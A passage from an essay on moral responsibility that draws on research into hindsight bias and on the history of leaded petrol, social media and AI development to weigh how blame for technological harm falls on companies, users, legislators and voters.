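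Some of this could be sensible learning. Suppose an official thinks a river is equally likely to have a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of flooding in any winter, so her best estimate is 5.5 per cent. If it floods, the higher figure becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and her best estimate for the next winter should rise to about 9.2 per cent. But 5.5 per cent was the right estimate before the flood, and people should judge her by that.

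Fischhoff's other two experiments tested whether people can recover that earlier estimate. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known it. When he asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points. In early 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague also asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, when asked to recall their predictions, people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

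Hindsight bias affects decisions about blame. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flood damage. Some judged this before any flood, as if at a hearing, and others after one, as if at a trial. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24 per cent of those judging in advance wanted the city to hire people to tend a bridge over the winter, while 56.9 per cent of those judging afterwards said it should have done so. The second figure includes a group whose instructions were meant to reduce the bias.

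Replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful one from 2021, with 890 people and an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and failed ones from 2024 and 2025. Both failed studies also examined symptoms of depression and may report the same data. In another recent experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people's estimates averaged 61 per cent in hindsight and 50 per cent in foresight, close to the gap Fischhoff found. The bias is probably real, though it may not appear in every group.

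Fischhoff thought it unfair to condemn people for a surprise that nobody could have ruled out. Blame should therefore depend on what people knew at the time or could easily have found out. The best evidence of this is what they wrote down before the harm.

### When the producers knew

Hindsight bias can't explain away the record on leaded petrol, because the refinery deaths and the experts' warnings all came before sales resumed in 1926. But it is a reason not to claim that the makers knew exactly what exhaust would do to the public, which even their critics couldn't prove. The makers deserve blame for selling a known poison in the 1920s without finding out what its exhaust did to people, and much more blame for selling it after Patterson's findings in 1965. In between they could plead ignorance, but they had funded most of the research that kept everyone from recognising the harm.

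The case against social media companies is weaker for the early years. They deliberately designed their products to hold people's attention, but it is less clear that anyone at Facebook in 2006 could have foreseen what this might do to teenagers, and researchers still disagree about the size of the effect. Facebook could no longer claim to be unaware of such harm once its own staff found that Instagram made some girls feel worse about their bodies.

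Fischhoff's results are also a reason to distrust people who now say they always knew social media would turn out badly. Tristan Harris can point to a talk he gave in 2017, but most others have only their memories, and the people who made predictions about Nixon misremembered those predictions within months.

Parents and legislators allowed the harm, if there was one, but they had much less information than the companies did. That reduces their blame more than it reduces their duty to fix the problem now. This duty falls more on legislators than on parents because legislators can make rules for every platform at once.

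### Developers who warn of disaster

Unlike the makers of leaded petrol, several AI developers have announced the danger themselves. Max Tegmark, quoted in Value the Markets' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, summed up the message of the four leading American executives as "so dangerous and so scary that I have to do it and nobody else". People disagree about whether the warning makes the developers more or less responsible for a disaster.

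Warning the public could make developers less responsible, because it gives other people a chance to protect themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, says in Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* that he wants the public to understand the risks and press politicians to act. If a developer asks for binding rules and the government refuses, the government shares responsibility for what follows. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023, and Congress has not created one.

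The opposite answer is that a warning removes the best excuse, because someone who says in public that his product might kill everyone can't later plead ignorance. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the sane response to such a statement would be to report the speaker to the authorities, whether or not one believes the prediction. Developers also can't easily claim that they were forced to continue. Stopping puts a company at a disadvantage to its competitors, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work when they thought it necessary.

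Both answers are partly right, because they compare the developer with different people. A developer who warns of the risk behaves better than one who knows the same facts and hides them, because he deceives nobody. But he may behave worse than one who sincerely and reasonably believes the product is safe, because he takes the risk knowingly. The warning reduces his blame for concealment but not for carrying on.

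A warning shifts responsibility to the people who hear it only to the extent that they can act on it. A surgeon's warning transfers part of the decision to the patient, because the patient can refuse the operation. Members of the public can't refuse a company's training run, but a legislature can block one, so it matters whether a developer who asks for rules also accepts them. OpenAI called for licensing in Washington but worked against stricter rules in Brussels and California.

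Some critics think AI executives' warnings are advertising. If the executives don't believe their own warnings, critics should accuse them of misleading people, which is bad but much less bad than knowingly risking lives.

Blaming developers for warning about AI risks would give them a reason to keep quiet. Courts and regulators can avoid this by penalising companies for what they do, never for what they disclose, as accident investigators in some industries try to do.

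#### "Somebody else would have done it"

Developers who warn about a technology's dangers but keep building it usually add that somebody else would build it anyway. Even if this is true, it is a poor moral excuse, because each company can truthfully claim to add little risk even when disaster is almost certain. Suppose five companies each run an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that can happen only once. The total risk is 22.6 per cent, and it would be 18.5 per cent if one company stayed out, so each adds about four percentage points. If each company instead runs a 50 per cent chance, the total risk is 96.9 per cent, and it would be 93.8 per cent with one company fewer, so each adds only about three points.

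If we measure responsibility only by the difference each company makes, we will excuse all five when the danger is greatest. Thompson's test avoids this because anyone who freely and knowingly helped cause the outcome is responsible, even if others did too. The excuse is stronger for a company that lowers the total risk, for example by inventing a safety method that its rivals adopt. A company that claims this should be able to identify the method and the rivals that use it.

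### Whether using a technology is consenting to it

Companies can also point out that people chose their products. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months, and use is good evidence that people find a product worth having, so it may seem odd to say that AI was imposed on them. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* replies that OpenAI and Anthropic released their systems "without our permission or consent" and never asked the public whether it wanted them. But nobody voted on the telephone either, and most new products would never appear if they needed a public vote first.

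Widespread use of a technology is weak evidence of consent, which requires that people know roughly what they are agreeing to and are able to refuse. Many people use a technology mainly because everyone else does. In a 2023 study of American college students by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues, users wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram while other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 and $10 to have everyone leave, themselves included. They valued the apps while others were using them, but would have preferred that nobody did. Work can create the same pressure, and Ohio State University makes the use of AI compulsory.

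Consent also covers only what people agreed to. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email has not approved an attempt to build superintelligence, even if her subscription helps to pay for it. Polls suggest that many Americans distinguish between using a chatbot and approving of such an attempt.

The most serious objection is that a technology can harm people who never chose to use it. In 1950, a child living beside a road breathed the exhaust from leaded petrol that drivers had chosen to buy. If AI's gravest risks are real, they fall on everyone, including people who have never opened a chatbot, and no user can consent for them. Some AI companies have set up unusual boards to serve the public interest, but the Ash Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, argues that no board can represent everyone whose life artificial general intelligence would change. It concludes that the public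 should first decide whether it wants the technology at all.

This objection can't depend on everyone agreeing, because a ban would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it, such as patients a new drug might have saved. Someone has to decide on behalf of people who disagree, and a legislature that voters can remove has a much better claim to do so than a company, even one with 100 million customers.

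People who use a technology may still share some responsibility for how its makers behave. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes her view that shoppers do nothing wrong when they buy clothes made in a sweatshop, yet share a political duty to oppose the conditions there. Similarly, people who pay for chatbots do nothing wrong, but they are connected to how the companies behave and have some reason to care about it.

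### What the public can be blamed for

The American public has favoured limits on AI since at least 2023, expected companies to build advanced AI anyway, and mostly voted on other matters. Each of these could be a reason to blame the public or to excuse it.

Favouring limits in a poll takes little effort, so it excuses people only a little. Expecting no limits was reasonable on the evidence and is not a fault in itself, but it can lead people to give up too soon. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, saying that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. He argues that this belief leaves the decision to a small group of technologists, who then have one less reason to explain themselves.

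Voting is the hardest of the three to judge. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* raises the objection that Young's model plays down the guilt of Americans who voted to continue the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush in 2004. If voters were to blame for that, they might also be to blame for electing people who left AI alone. But the choice was clearer in 2004, when the war was a central issue and the president who had started it was on the ballot. Until 2026 neither party had a distinct position on AI, so even a voter who cared about it more than anything else would often have had nobody to vote for. Blaming voters is fairer when the choice is clearer, so it would be more reasonable after the 2026 midterms, in which dozens of winning candidates had backed a pause on data centres. Even then, one vote has to cover every issue, and it isn't wrong to choose a candidate because of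 the cost of living.

Blaming the public as a whole is also unfair to some of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* presents this as a central problem for any theory of group blame, because the group includes people who did nothing to cause the harm. Here, they include people who wrote letters, signed petitions and went to council meetings. Thompson's objection to blaming whole organisations also applies, since "we all let it happen" gives a campaigner and a lobbyist the same share of the blame.

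When officials or petitioners asked voters directly about limits on data centres, most were willing to impose them. Members of Congress could have voted on frontier AI at any time after 2023 without waiting to be asked. They had polls, warnings from executives, and the power to summon those executives. The public's share of the blame so far is therefore small, and is mostly for making it safe for politicians to do nothing. Its responsibility to act from now on is larger. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who expects AI to take his job, did not cause this and could not have stopped it alone. On Young's account, he would still have a duty to join others in trying to stop it, as the sweatshop workers did, but a much lighter duty than the people who write the rules.
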